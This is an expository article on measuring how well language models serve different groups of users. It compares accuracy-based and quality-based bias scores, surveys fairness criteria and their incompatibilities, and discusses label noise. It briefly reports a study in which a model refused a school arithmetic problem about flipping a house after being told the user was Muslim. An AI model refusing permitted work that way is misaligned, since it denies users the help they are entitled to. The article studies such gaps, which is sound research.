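# Measuring performance gaps between user groups in language models: accuracy-based and quality-based bias scores compared

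## Two ways to define a performance gap between groups of users

People use language models to look up facts, draft letters, write code and get advice, and the same model can do these tasks better for some groups of users than for others. This difference is called a performance gap. The members of a group share a trait such as gender, dialect, native language or education. For example, a person who writes in a regional dialect may get a wrong answer to a question that the model answers correctly in standard English, or an answer that is correct but vague.

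Writers on the harms of AI call such gaps "quality-of-service harm". *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) defines this as a disparity in how useful a model is to users from different sociodemographic groups. It traces many of these disparities to training data that over-represents native English speakers from wealthy Western countries, and cites studies that found worse performance for speakers of non-standard varieties in text classification, machine translation, question answering and conversation. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a review of measures used in AI ethics evaluations, counts 53 measures of quality-of-service harm and separates them from measures of allocative harm, meaning unequal access to resources. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) likewise separates unequal performance from representational harm, meaning biased associations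 about a group. These categories can overlap, since a worker whose AI tools work badly for her may end up earning less.

Evaluators usually express the gap as one number, a bias score, and they have two ways of getting it. If the task has a known right answer, they compare accuracy between groups, which gives the discriminative bias score. If the output is open-ended, like a letter or a piece of advice, they compare average quality, which gives the generative bias score. ("Discriminative" here has nothing to do with discrimination in law. It is the machine-learning word for tasks that sort inputs into classes.)

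### Harm to the user and harm to people in the text

Much of the older research on algorithmic fairness concerns the people a system describes or ranks, rather than the people typing the requests. *Exploring Safety-Utility Trade-Offs in Personalized Language Models* (Vijjini, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi, 2024) sorts biases into three types. Subject bias concerns the group a text is about, as when a user asks whether a Christian or a Muslim seen fleeing an attack planted the bomb, and the model answers with a stereotype. Persona bias arises when the model plays a member of a group ("Talk to me like you are Muslim") and produces toxic or stereotyped speech. Personalization bias arises when the user reveals an identity and the answers get worse or change in some other harmful way. In the paper's example, a model worked through a school arithmetic problem about a man who buys a house, repairs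 it and makes a profit. When told that the user was Muslim, it objected that the question promoted illegal activities such as flipping a house, and gave no correct answer.

In the OpenAI study *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) make a related distinction. First-person fairness is fairness towards the user in the chat, while third-person fairness is fairness towards people whom an AI system ranks or judges, such as job applicants and borrowers. They argue that first-person fairness needs more attention in chatbots, since individuals may use a chatbot more to write their own résumé than to screen other people's. One conversation can involve both kinds. If Lakisha asks for help with a reference letter for Emily, a poor letter is bad service to Lakisha and also hurts Emily.

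Performance gaps between user groups are a matter of first-person fairness. In Vijjini and colleagues' scheme, personalization bias is the type of bias that produces them, but they can also have other causes. For example, a user who never states an identity can still get worse service because the model handles her dialect poorly.

The distinction matters because evaluators cannot tell from the arithmetic which kind of harm they have measured. *Fairness Definitions in Language Models Explained* (Doan, Chu and colleagues, 2024) lists "performance disparities" as one family of fairness definitions for large models. One of its examples is GPT-3.5's accuracy on questions that mention a man and a woman but don't give enough information to tell which of them was, say, the secretary. Accuracy was 53.14% for the male group and 55.02% for the female group. This accuracy gap is between groups of people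 mentioned in the questions, so it is not evidence of whether women who use GPT-3.5 get more or fewer correct answers than men do.

### Social bias and statistical bias

"Bias" also has a statistical meaning, which causes confusion in this field. An estimator is biased if it is too high or too low on average, like a bathroom scale that reads a kilo heavy. This sense implies nothing about injustice. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, call "biased" an overloaded term and use "group-wise model performance disparities" for the social kind. They separate the two because they found that many common measures of social bias are themselves statistically biased, since sampling noise makes them overstate the gap.

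Other researchers draw the distinction differently. In *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018), Mitchell, Potash and colleagues complained of "wildly inconsistent terminology" in the fairness literature. *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (2020) explains that they define statistical bias as a mismatch between the world as it is and the world according to the data, and societal bias as a mismatch between the world as it should be and the world as it is. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) uses "bias" for a fact about a system, without moral judgement, and "fairness" for the moral question. Some scholars reject such a clean split. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes work that treats bias as tied to existing discrimination rather than as an error in prediction, and gives the example of an algorithm at Austria's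 public employment service that amplified discrimination against women.

A bias score that measures a performance gap is closest to the factual usage of "bias", because it is a measured difference between social groups. Subtracting one group's result from another's does not show whether the difference is unjust, or who or what caused it.

### The two scores

Both names come from Reusens, Borchert and colleagues (2024), in *Native Design Bias*, who studied whether models serve native English speakers better than non-native ones. They collected 12,519 prompts from 124 people for ten existing datasets and fed them to five models. For classification tasks they took the accuracy on native speakers' prompts, minus the accuracy on non-native speakers' prompts. In general form, for user groups A and B, the discriminative bias score is

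D = Acc(A) − Acc(B),

where Acc(A) is the share of group A's requests on which the model's answer matches the ground truth, that is, the label in the answer key.

Open-ended tasks have no such label, so a quality metric m takes its place. It assigns a number m(x, o) to an output o, given the request x. The generative bias score is

G = mean of m(x, o) over group A − mean of m(x, o) over group B.

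The metric can be a formula, a rating by people, or a rating by an LLM judge, a language model that scores model outputs. Reusens and colleagues used formulas such as BLEU, which counts the word sequences two texts share. They compared each output with the same model's answer to the original prompt in the dataset.

In an invented example, a benefits office uses an AI assistant to classify each sender as eligible or not eligible for a benefit, based on their message, and to write the replies. The office checks 150 messages from each of two user groups. The assistant classifies the sender correctly for 135 messages from group A (90% accuracy) and 126 from group B (84%). On a quality scale from 1 to 5, its replies average 4.1 for group A and 3.9 for group B. The discriminative score is therefore 0.06, or six percentage points, and the generative score is 0.2 points, both in favour of group A.

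### One form for both

The two scores share a structure. Ethayarajh (2020), in *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?*, writes c(y, ŷ) for the cost of predicting ŷ when the true label is y, where every cost lies between zero and some maximum. The "groupwise disparity" is the difference between the groups in expected cost:

δ = E_A[c(y, ŷ)] − E_B[c(y, ŷ)].

Suppose that a wrong prediction costs 1 and a right one costs nothing. A group's expected cost is then its error rate, which is one minus its accuracy, and so

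δ = (1 − Acc(A)) − (1 − Acc(B)) = −D.

For the benefits assistant, this is 0.10 − 0.16 = −0.06. The sign is the opposite of the accuracy gap's because a higher loss means worse performance. Using other losses and restricting the comparison to certain cases gives gaps in particular types of error, such as the rate at which eligible people are refused. These gaps matter when the groups differ in the share of their members who are truly eligible.

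Ethayarajh defines the cost only for a label and a prediction, but the subtraction also works without a label. Let M be the highest score on the quality scale, and let the cost of an output be its shortfall, M − m(x, o). M then cancels in the subtraction, so δ = −G. The benefits assistant's replies fall short of the maximum score of 5 by an average of 0.9 for group A and 1.1 for group B, so δ = 0.9 − 1.1 = −0.2.

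Ethayarajh's own trial already went beyond scoring answers as right or wrong. It used sentence pairs that several people had labelled, treated genres of text as the groups, and defined the cost as the share of labellers who disagreed with the official label. The cost was 0.154 for government documents and 0.124 for everything else. The formula handles this gap between genres the same way it would handle a social bias.

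Because the two scores use the same algebra, any real difference between them has to come from what the cost includes and who sets it.

### What changes between them

Classification outputs can be checked against answers fixed in advance, but open-ended outputs have to be judged afterwards, and the choice of who or what judges them can change the score. Reusens and colleagues used the model's own answer to the original prompt as the reference, reasoning that the best answer depends on the model and the context. Prompts therefore score higher when they lead the model back to that answer. In the paraphrasing task, native speakers reworded sentences freely, while non-native speakers mostly kept the structure and swapped in synonyms. All five models scored better for non-native speakers on this task, plausibly because of this difference in rewording. The higher scores are weak evidence of better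 service, since a metric can favour one group's way of writing regardless of what the model does.

Answer keys also involve judgement, though less of it and at an earlier stage. In one of Reusens and colleagues' classification tasks, the correct answer was the rating that the writer of a food review intended. The models often guessed too high for native speakers. GPT-4o's wrong guesses were too positive about 50% of the time for non-native speakers, about 60% for native speakers and 70% for native speakers from Western countries, which Reusens and colleagues attributed to cultural differences. Accuracy on this task was higher for non-native speakers, whereas several models were more accurate for native speakers on tasks with an objective answer.

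The two gaps are also measured on different scales. An accuracy gap of six percentage points means that nine more people in group B got a wrong classification. A quality gap of 0.2 on a five-point scale can't be interpreted as concretely until someone explains how a 3.9 reply differs from a 4.1 reply. Dividing 0.2 by the length of the scale, which runs four points from 1 to 5, gives 0.05. This is close to the accuracy gap of 0.06 only because of the units, so it doesn't show that the two harms are about equally large.

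Chatbots can give different answers to the same request, so the quality of service for one user is an average over the outputs the model might have produced. Eloundou and colleagues therefore compare distributions of responses rather than single pairs. In one of their examples, ChatGPT suggested a different mix of educational and engineering projects depending on whether the user's name sounded male or female. Changing "5" to "some" in the request made the two distributions the same. They also subtract reverse stereotypes from stereotypes, because a model that advises Mary to become a nurse on one run may give John that advice on the next. Classification outputs can also vary randomly, but many different wordings map to the same label, so the randomness affects the score less.

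Refusals are hard to score under both definitions. With an answer key, a refusal normally counts as an error, and a reply in the wrong format may too. Reusens and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it followed the instructions or if they could determine the classification automatically. When the model Haiku explained why one option was better than another, and so mentioned both, they marked the reply as inaccurate. An accuracy gap can therefore reflect differences in how often the model doesn't know the answer, refuses, or adds an explanation. In open-ended use, a refusal may even be the best reply. Vijjini and colleagues score a refusal as a failure on a mathematics question and as a success on a request for something dangerous, and they report the two results on separate axes, utility and safety. An evaluator who wants a single score for open-ended replies has to decide how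 to score a refusal for each request.

A gap of zero is not always the right target. It seems natural for accuracy, since hardly anyone would argue that one group should get more wrong answers, but in many cases a good system should treat groups differently. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 of them treat any difference between groups as unfair. They contrast these with questions whose correct answers require a distinction. For example, a US shop that bans headwear for its employees may refuse a baseball cap but has to make reasonable accommodation for a hijab. Their benchmarks concern people described in the text, but a similar problem exists for users. Eloundou and colleagues note that a chatbot cannot reliably infer a person's demographic traits from a name, which counts against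 varying answers by name, but that tailoring answers to a group may make them more useful to the person who asked.

Most of this tension goes away if the metric measures quality rather than sameness. Because m(x, o) depends on the request, two users can get different replies that serve them equally well, and G is then zero. A metric that compares every output with one fixed reference text can count a useful adaptation as a loss.

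A gap can also close because the better-served group gets worse results. If the benefits assistant's accuracy for group A fell to group B's 84%, the gap would vanish. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls this "levelling down" and argues that it brings no direct benefit to the disadvantaged group. A report should therefore give each group's score as well as the gap.

### Signs, ratios and many groups

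A signed gap, such as D = +0.06, shows which group does better, while an absolute gap, |D|, shows only the size of the difference. The choice matters when evaluators average over tasks. If the gap is +6 points on one task and −6 on another, the signed average is zero and the absolute average is six. In Reusens and colleagues' open-ended tasks, most models favoured native speakers on writing stories and news articles, while all of them favoured non-native speakers on paraphrasing and medical articles, so these gaps partly cancel out in a pooled signed score.

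Ratios express the gap in relative terms. *Fair Enough* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2023) mentions the "80% rule", under which a ratio between groups should not fall below 0.8. The benefits assistant passes, at 84/90 = 0.93, but the ratio of its error rates is 16/10, so group B's error rate is 60% higher. The gap can therefore look mild or severe depending on whether the ratio uses success rates or error rates. Ratios are even less suitable for ratings, because they also depend on where the scale starts. The ratio is 3.9/4.1 = 0.95 on the 1 to 5 scale but would be 2.9/3.1 = 0.94 if the same ratings ran from 0 to 4, while the difference would still be 0.2.

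With more than two groups, evaluators start with a disaggregated evaluation, which reports the metric separately for each group. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) argues that overall averages hide differences between groups and so cannot ensure fairness. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (2021) suggests stating each group's result relative to the best-served group to make disparities easy to see. It also warns that people may experience a system differently even without a measured disparity.

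Summary metrics condense the scores of many groups into one number. In *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*, Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah (2021) reviewed 146 papers and sorted 22 metrics into three types. A pairwise metric compares groups two at a time and averages the results. A background metric compares each group with a common baseline, such as all users together or a privileged group. A multi-group metric, such as the range or the standard deviation, uses all the scores at once.

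The table applies the usual summaries to two invented models and four invented groups. Across the four groups, Model X has accuracies of 90, 88, 84 and 78%, and Model Y has 90, 78, 78 and 78%.

| Summary metric | Calculation | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-group accuracy | lowest score | 78 | 78 |
| Best-minus-worst gap | highest score minus lowest | 12 | 12 |
| Worst-to-best ratio | lowest score divided by highest | 0.87 | 0.87 |
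| Worst-to-mean ratio | lowest score divided by the groups' mean | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Largest deviation | greatest distance from the mean | 7 | 9 |
| Mean absolute deviation | average distance from the mean | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Standard deviation | square root of the variance (dividing by the number of groups minus one) | 5.3 | 6.0 |

Model Y is worse, since no group does better under it and two do worse. Three of the summaries have the same value for both models. The worst-to-mean ratio makes Y look fairer, because the two additional groups it serves badly lower the mean. X scores better only on the measures of spread, and Y's largest deviation is for the group it serves well.

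So the choice of summary carries a view of what matters. As *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) notes, the best-minus-worst gap puts worst-case equity first, while the variance reflects dispersion across all the groups. Vijjini and colleagues use a standard deviation across user identities as their score for personalization bias. Han and colleagues tie many of these summaries together with the generalized mean of positive numbers v₁, …, vₙ:

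M_p = ((v₁^p + … + vₙ^p) / n)^(1/p).

At p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p grows, larger values get more weight. At infinity the result is the maximum, and at minus infinity it is the minimum. An evaluator who cares about the worst-served group would apply a low p to raw scores or a high p to gaps. Han and colleagues recommend raw scores when the main concern is the welfare of the worst-off group, and gaps or ratios when it is equality between groups. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026) notes that different metrics can give inconsistent results and proposes an index of their disagreement, which rescales each metric to between 0 and 1 and averages the distances between them.

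### A rival vocabulary

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), the best-known benchmark in this area, uses these terms differently. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) tested 30 models and reported "fairness" and "bias" as separate metrics. They use "fairness" to refer to disparities in task accuracy across social groups, and "bias" to refer to "a systematic asymmetry in language choice" in the text a model generates, with no explicit relation to accuracy. What Reusens and colleagues call discriminative bias would count as a fairness result in HELM.

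HELM measures fairness in two ways. In a counterfactual test, the evaluators take an existing request and change only the features that signal a group, for instance by rewriting Standard American English with features of African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety of English. This gives tight control, but the altered text still comes from one group, with only its spelling and vocabulary changed to resemble another's, and Liang and colleagues concede that the test misses more complex differences between groups. Where the data carry group labels, they report performance on each group's real text instead. OPT, the most accurate of the 30 models on a collection of tweets, needed 1.506 bits per byte to predict White English and 2.114 for AAE (lower is better). HELM's groups include people mentioned in the text as well as speakers.

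HELM's bias metric is based on word counts. If a model's outputs contain five male terms and two female ones, the shares are 5/7 and 2/7, each 0.214 from an even split, so the score is 0.214. The calculation uses neither the user's group nor the quality of the answers, so a model could mention men and women equally often and still write worse letters for female users. HELM's "bias" and the generative bias score both concern open-ended text, but a low value on one is not evidence of a low value on the other.

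### Reading the invented gaps

The manager of the benefits office now has two gaps to interpret, six percentage points in accuracy and 0.2 points in ratings. The accuracy gap might mean that the assistant understands group B's messages less well, that group B sends more complicated cases, or that the nine extra errors in 150 messages are due to chance. The ratings gap might reflect worse replies, or raters who prefer the style that group A's messages tend to elicit. Both scores favour group A, but whether this counts as confirmation depends on whether the two usually move together and whether either predicts what happens to the people who wrote in.

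## What an accuracy gap means in theory

The benefits assistant correctly classifies the sender of 90% of group A's messages and 84% of group B's. This gap can arise even if the assistant recognises eligible people equally well in both groups, and ineligible people equally well too.

Suppose that 100 of the 150 senders in group A are truly eligible, but only 40 of the 150 in group B. The share of a group's cases whose true label is positive is its base rate, p, which is 67% for A and 27% for B. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of eligible people whom the assistant classifies as eligible, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of ineligible people whom it classifies as ineligible. Accuracy is the average of these rates, weighted by the base rate:

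Acc = p × TPR + (1 − p) × TNR.

Let the TPR be 95% and the TNR 80% in both groups. For group A, the assistant gets 95 of the 100 eligible people right and 40 of the 50 ineligible people, 135 in all. For group B it gets 38 of 40 and 88 of 110, or 126. Group B's accuracy is lower only because more of its messages are of the kind that the assistant more often gets wrong. When the groups share both rates, the gap simplifies to

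D = (p_A − p_B) × (TPR − TNR) = 0.40 × 0.15 = 0.06.

If the rates differ as well, the gap has three parts. Writing p̄, TPR̄ and TNR̄ for the averages of the two groups' values,

D = (p_A − p_B)(TPR̄ − TNR̄) + p̄(TPR_A − TPR_B) + (1 − p̄)(TNR_A − TNR_B).

The first term comes from the case mix and the other two from how well the model handles each kind of case. These terms can cancel out. Suppose the assistant wrongly refuses 3 eligible people and wrongly accepts 12 ineligible people in group A, while in group B it wrongly refuses 12 and wrongly accepts 3. Each group has 15 errors, so accuracy is 90% for both and D is zero. But the assistant refuses 3% of eligible people in group A (3 of 100) and 30% in group B (12 of 40).

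### Other criteria for the same predictions

Fairness researchers have defined several conditions that can replace or supplement equal accuracy. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) introduced equalized odds, which requires the prediction to be independent of the group once the true label is known. For yes-or-no labels, this means equal TPRs and equal TNRs. Demographic parity, also called statistical parity or independence, requires the model to classify the same share of each group as positive, whatever the true labels are. Sufficiency requires the true label to be independent of the group once the prediction is known. For yes-or-no predictions, this means an equal positive predictive value (PPV), the share of people classified as eligible who really are, and an equal negative predictive value (NPV), the share of people classified as not eligible who really are not. *A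 Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML* (2018) lists equality of accuracy as a separate criterion, so a discriminative bias score of zero does not show that a model meets any of the others.

The table applies them to both versions of the example (all figures are percentages).

| | Same rates: A | Same rates: B | Mirrored errors: A | Mirrored errors: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 67 | 27 | 67 | 27 |
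| Accuracy | 90 | 84 | 90 | 90 |
| TPR | 95 | 95 | 97 | 70 |
| TNR | 80 | 80 | 76 | 97 |
| Classified as eligible | 70 | 40 | 73 | 21 |
| PPV | 90 | 63 | 89 | 90 |
| NPV | 89 | 98 | 93 | 90 |

The assistant satisfies equalized odds but fails the other criteria when its error rates are the same for both groups. If the errors are mirrored instead, it satisfies equal accuracy and comes close to sufficiency, but it refuses eligible people in group B ten times as often as those in group A.

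### Which criteria can hold together

No amount of tuning would make the assistant satisfy all of these at once. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived an identity that links the quantities in the table. With FPR for the false positive rate (1 − TNR), it is

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

If two groups have the same PPV and the same TPR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. For example, to raise group B's PPV from 63% to group A's 90% while keeping the TPR at 95%, the assistant would have to cut group B's false positive rate from 20% to 3.6% (4 of 110 ineligible people). It would then have to be much more accurate on ineligible people in group B than on those in group A.

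Chouldechova wrote about COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates how likely defendants are to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. The tool's maker replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. In the data, from Broward County in Florida, 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Because these rates differed, both findings could be true, and equal PPVs made some imbalance in the error rates unavoidable.

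*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for models that output a probability. The first of its three conditions is that scores are calibrated in each group, so that 70% of the people in each group with a score of 0.7 are truly positive. The other two are that truly positive people have the same average score in both groups, and that truly negative people do too. All three conditions can hold only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

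Suppose eligible people have the same average score x in both groups, and ineligible people have the same average score y. In a calibrated group with base rate p, the average score equals the base rate, so px + (1 − p)y = p. If x is below 1, this rearranges to y/(1 − x) = p/(1 − p). The left side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be equal. If x is 1, then y is 0 and prediction is perfect. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that if these conditions nearly hold, then the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

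When base rates differ, the pairs work out as follows:

- Equalized odds and sufficiency hold together only if prediction is perfect.
- Equalized odds and demographic parity hold together only if TPR equals FPR, which means that the predictions carry no information about the label.
- Sufficiency and demographic parity cannot hold together, because the PPV, the NPV and the share of positive classifications jointly fix the base rate.
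- Equalized odds and equal accuracy hold together only if TPR equals TNR.

Whenever base rates differ and the model makes mistakes, an evaluator can find some fairness criterion that the model fails. The evaluator therefore needs to explain why that criterion matters in the case at hand. For the benefits office, a wrongful refusal probably harms the sender more than a wrongful acceptance, which is a reason to look at the TPR before overall accuracy.

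### Why the best possible predictor can be unequal

Base rates are only one respect in which groups differ. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, describe four basic patterns. In terms of the benefits office, they are:

- Covariate shift. The groups send different kinds of message, but a given message implies the same chance of eligibility whoever sent it. Group B might send more vague messages, for instance.
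- Outcome shift. The groups send the same kinds of message, but the same message implies different chances of eligibility because of something it leaves out, such as the sender's savings.
- Label shift. The base rates differ, but eligible people write alike in both groups, and so do ineligible people. The version of the example with the same rates fits this pattern.
- Presentation shift. The base rates are the same, but eligible people in the two groups describe their situation differently, perhaps in different dialects.

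Real data can combine several of these. Pfohl and colleagues assume that some unobserved factor varies between the groups, rather than treating group membership itself as the cause.

They then consider the Bayes-optimal predictor, which outputs the true probability of a positive label for every input. No model can do better with the same information, but optimality does not guarantee equal performance across groups in any of the four patterns. Suppose this predictor is right on 95% of clear messages and 70% of vague ones, whichever group sent them. If 80% of group A's messages are clear, accuracy for A is 0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 70% = 90%. If 56% of group B's are clear, accuracy for B is 84%. This is the same six-point gap as before, now caused by covariate shift, and no better model could close it by reading the same messages.

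Using group membership can also change a predictor's errors. Under label shift, a predictor that ignores group membership satisfies equalized odds. One that uses it will treat an ambiguous message as probably eligible if it comes from group A, where two thirds of senders are eligible, and as probably ineligible if it comes from group B. This improves the predictions but violates equalized odds. Pfohl and colleagues add that if the input almost completely reveals the group, a predictor behaves as if it had been given the group. A recognisable dialect could have this effect in a language model, although their experiments used simulated data and census tables, not text.

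All of this assumes that the data represent the people of interest. Selection bias arises when they don't, because the chance of entering the data depends on the input, the label or the group. If it depends only on the input, or only on the group, an optimal predictor that uses both remains valid for the full population. If it depends on the label and the group together, the predictor can be wrong by different amounts in different groups. In one of Pfohl and colleagues' simulations, the data included 80% of negative cases, 50% of positive cases from the first group and 25% of positive cases from the second. People with a true chance of 50% would then appear to have a chance of 38% in the first group and 24% in the second. Testing on data collected in the same way will not reveal these errors.

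### Controlling for case mix

If case mix can produce a gap, evaluators need a way to remove its effect. Pfohl and colleagues use weighting. The evaluator picks a control variable V, such as the true label or the clarity of the message, and estimates how likely a case with each value of V is to come from group B. Each case in the whole population then gets a weight proportional to that probability, which gives the population group B's mix of V. Finally, the evaluator subtracts the population's weighted performance from group B's actual performance:

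T_B = performance in group B − weighted performance in the population.

In the version where the groups have the same TPR and TNR, the pooled TPR is 95% and the pooled TNR is 80%. Weighted to group B's mix of 40 eligible and 110 ineligible people, these rates give an accuracy of 84%, the same as group B's own accuracy. T_B is therefore zero, and the base rates account for the whole gap.

A weighted comparison can still miss a difference between groups if the metric is poorly chosen. In the version with mirrored errors, the weighted accuracy is 90.3% and group B's is 90%, so T_B is almost zero again. If the evaluator compares TPRs instead, the population has 89% and group B has 70%. Pfohl and colleagues ran the comparison on several metrics, including the TPR and the TNR.

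The choice of V also rests on an assumption about how the data arose. Controlling for the input is enough under covariate shift, and controlling for the true label is enough under label shift if the model does not use the group. Neither is enough in general under outcome or presentation shift. Pfohl and colleagues tried the method on Californian census records, comparing racial and ethnic groups. The input variables explained much of the difference in performance when the task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, but generally did not when it was to predict enrolment in public health insurance.

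A further assumption is that the model fits the data well. Suppose the assistant has never learned to read vague messages and gets only half of them right. Its accuracy is then 86% for group A and 75% for group B, so the gap grows from 6 points to about 11. Weighting by clarity still gives a T_B of zero, because the assistant is equally bad at vague messages from both groups. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge this limit. It seems serious for chatbots, since nobody knows the best achievable accuracy on most requests.

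### Explained gaps can still harm people

Suppose the evaluator has chosen the right control variable and found that case mix explains the whole gap. Group B still got 24 wrong classifications and group A 15. Chouldechova shows how directly such errors can turn into harm. Under a simple sentencing rule that gives high-risk defendants the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum, the difference in average penalty between Black and white defendants who do not reoffend is

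(maximum − minimum) × (FPR_Black − FPR_white).

Nothing in this formula depends on why the false positive rates differ.

An explanation often accounts for only part of a gap. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Chouldechova found that the odds of a high-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. After adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge, they were still 1.72 times as high. Even this adjustment may make the tool look fairer than it is, since a record of prior offences depends partly on whom the police arrest.

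A gap that reflects a harder task isn't necessarily permanent. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* (Petersen, Holm and colleagues, 2023) splits a model's expected squared error in each group into three parts. Estimator bias is the average deviation from the best possible prediction, estimator variance comes from the particular training sample, and irreducible error is what even the best predictor would get wrong. More data from a group can reduce its bias and variance but not its irreducible error. The paper cites chest X-ray models that did worse on women than on men for some diseases even when trained only on women, possibly because breast tissue obscures part of the image.

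But the "irreducible" part depends on what information the model receives. Petersen and colleagues argue that developers can often reduce it by collecting different or better measurements. For example, the benefits assistant could ask a follow-up question whenever a message is vague. If this made every vague message clear, the best possible accuracy would be 95% for both groups, and the covariate-shift gap would disappear without making anyone worse off. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) also warns against attributing such gaps to biology too quickly, citing an analysis in which confounders, label errors and differences in recording quality were plausible alternative explanations.

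I'd treat a case-mix explanation as evidence about which remedy will work, and not as an acquittal.

### When the answer key is wrong

The calculations so far assume that the true labels are correct. Suppose the benefits office's answer key consists of past decisions by caseworkers, who wrongly turned down 10 eligible people in group B. If the assistant classified all 10 as eligible, its correct answers were scored as errors, and its real accuracy for group B is 136 of 150, or 91%. If it agreed with the caseworkers on all 10, its real accuracy is 116 of 150, or 77%. The measured gap is 6 points, but the real gap could be almost 13 points, or less than a point in group B's favour.

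Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) did this kind of analysis for COMPAS in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*. The data record arrests, while the outcome of interest is whether a person committed another crime. They derived limits on the true error rates for any given share of hidden reoffenders, meaning people who reoffended but were not arrested. They assumed that no arrests were false and that the records for Black defendants were complete. They then supposed that white defendants reoffended as often as Black defendants did, which would mean that 12% of white defendants were hidden reoffenders. The white false positive rate, measured at 23%, could then be anywhere from about 4% to 29%. Even with equal reoffending, the racial disparities in error rates were larger than the measured ones in most of the scenarios.

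Random errors in the answer key also distort gaps. *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (2022) simulated a majority group with 40% of its labels flipped, and even the best possible classifier had measured true positive and true negative rates of only 0.6 in that group. Its measured rates were different in a minority group with a different noise level, so it failed equalized odds purely because of the label errors.

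*Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022) examined the "No Finding" labels that an automatic labeller had assigned to a large set of X-rays. Label quality was worst for the oldest patients and best for those aged 18 to 40, and the models' measured performance followed the same pattern. Some of the apparent age gap may therefore come from errors in the labels.

Models can also learn errors in the answer key. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) describes an experiment that relabelled 25% of one group's positive medical images as negative before training. When a classifier could not reliably identify the group from an image, the models showed no significant loss of performance, because they learned the right pattern from the correctly labelled group. When the groups were easy to tell apart, performance fell more for the mislabelled group. Petersen and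 colleagues point out that this damage is undetectable if the test labels contain the same errors. If a model repeated the caseworkers' mistakes, the test would score them as correct.

Demographic parity is less exposed to this problem because it does not use the labels. *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (2022) finds that decisions made under it are robust to biased judgements of who is qualified. But demographic parity also ignores whether the decisions are correct. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) notes that researchers often admit that their labels may be biased but rarely measure the bias. The obvious check for a performance gap between user groups is to have independent experts relabel a sample from each group.

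### Carrying the criteria over to generated text

Equalized odds and sufficiency both need a true label, which a letter or a piece of advice doesn't have. Sterlie, Weng and Feragen (2024), in *Generalizing Fairness to Generative Language Models via Reformulation of Non-discrimination Criteria*, avoided this problem by sorting each output into a category. Independence then means the category does not depend on gender. When they asked GPT-4 for 3,000 short anecdotes about people in various professions, 94% followed the usual stereotypes, such as female librarians and male electricians.

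The tests for equalized odds (also called separation) and sufficiency again used questions with known correct answers. A nurse and a doctor give different answers to a medical exam question, the prompt adds that "he" or "she" is right, and the model has to say who is right. When the nurse was right, GPT-4 wrongly chose the doctor 59% of the time if the pronoun was "he" and 28% of the time if it was "she". When the doctor was right, it wrongly chose the nurse 0% of the time for "he" and 18% for "she". With equal numbers of both cases, accuracy would be 70.5% for "he" and 77% for "she". This gap of 6.5 points hides a 31-point gap in how often the model wrongly chose the doctor.

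GPT-4 is now an old model, so these rates are weak evidence about current models. The pronouns also refer to people in the text, not users. The method works only because it turns generation back into classification, and Sterlie and colleagues acknowledge that sorting outputs into categories loses information, including tone.

Demographic parity carries over more easily. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) defines group fairness as approximately equal average scores from a reward model, which rates the quality of outputs. Between two groups, this means a generative bias score close to zero. But each group has its own prompts, so case mix matters too. Suppose the benefits assistant's replies to eligible people score half a point higher on average than those to ineligible people, perhaps because good news is easier to write. The difference in base rates then produces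 a quality gap of 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.2 points, the whole gap in the example. Group A would come out ahead on both bias scores for the same reason, so their agreement would not be evidence that the assistant serves group B worse on comparable requests.

*Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens* (2025) tests whether the claims in long responses differ more between groups than within them. The comparison allows for random variation in the outputs, but it doesn't measure their quality.

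### Can a general-purpose model satisfy them?

The benefits assistant has one task and one population. In *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) argue that the criteria no longer work without such limits. Group fairness is defined for a specific population, and a general-purpose model has no identifiable one. It serves many populations in many uses, each with its own sensitive attributes, so the combinations multiply. Developers also can't simply remove information about a sensitive attribute. Gender may have no place in a lending decision, but a model may need it to give medical advice or to help with an email about a conflict at work. Anthis and colleagues conclude that fairness in the strict sense is intractable for such models, even on a single metric.

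The claim about populations relies on *Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021), whose theorems are narrower than this use suggests. Lechner and colleagues studied fixed representations of data, meaning transformations applied once, before anyone knows the task. They proved that only classifiers that give everyone the same answer can guarantee demographic parity for every possible population. They also proved that, apart from trivial cases, no representation can both allow accurate predictions on two different tasks and guarantee that every classifier built on it satisfies equalized odds for both.

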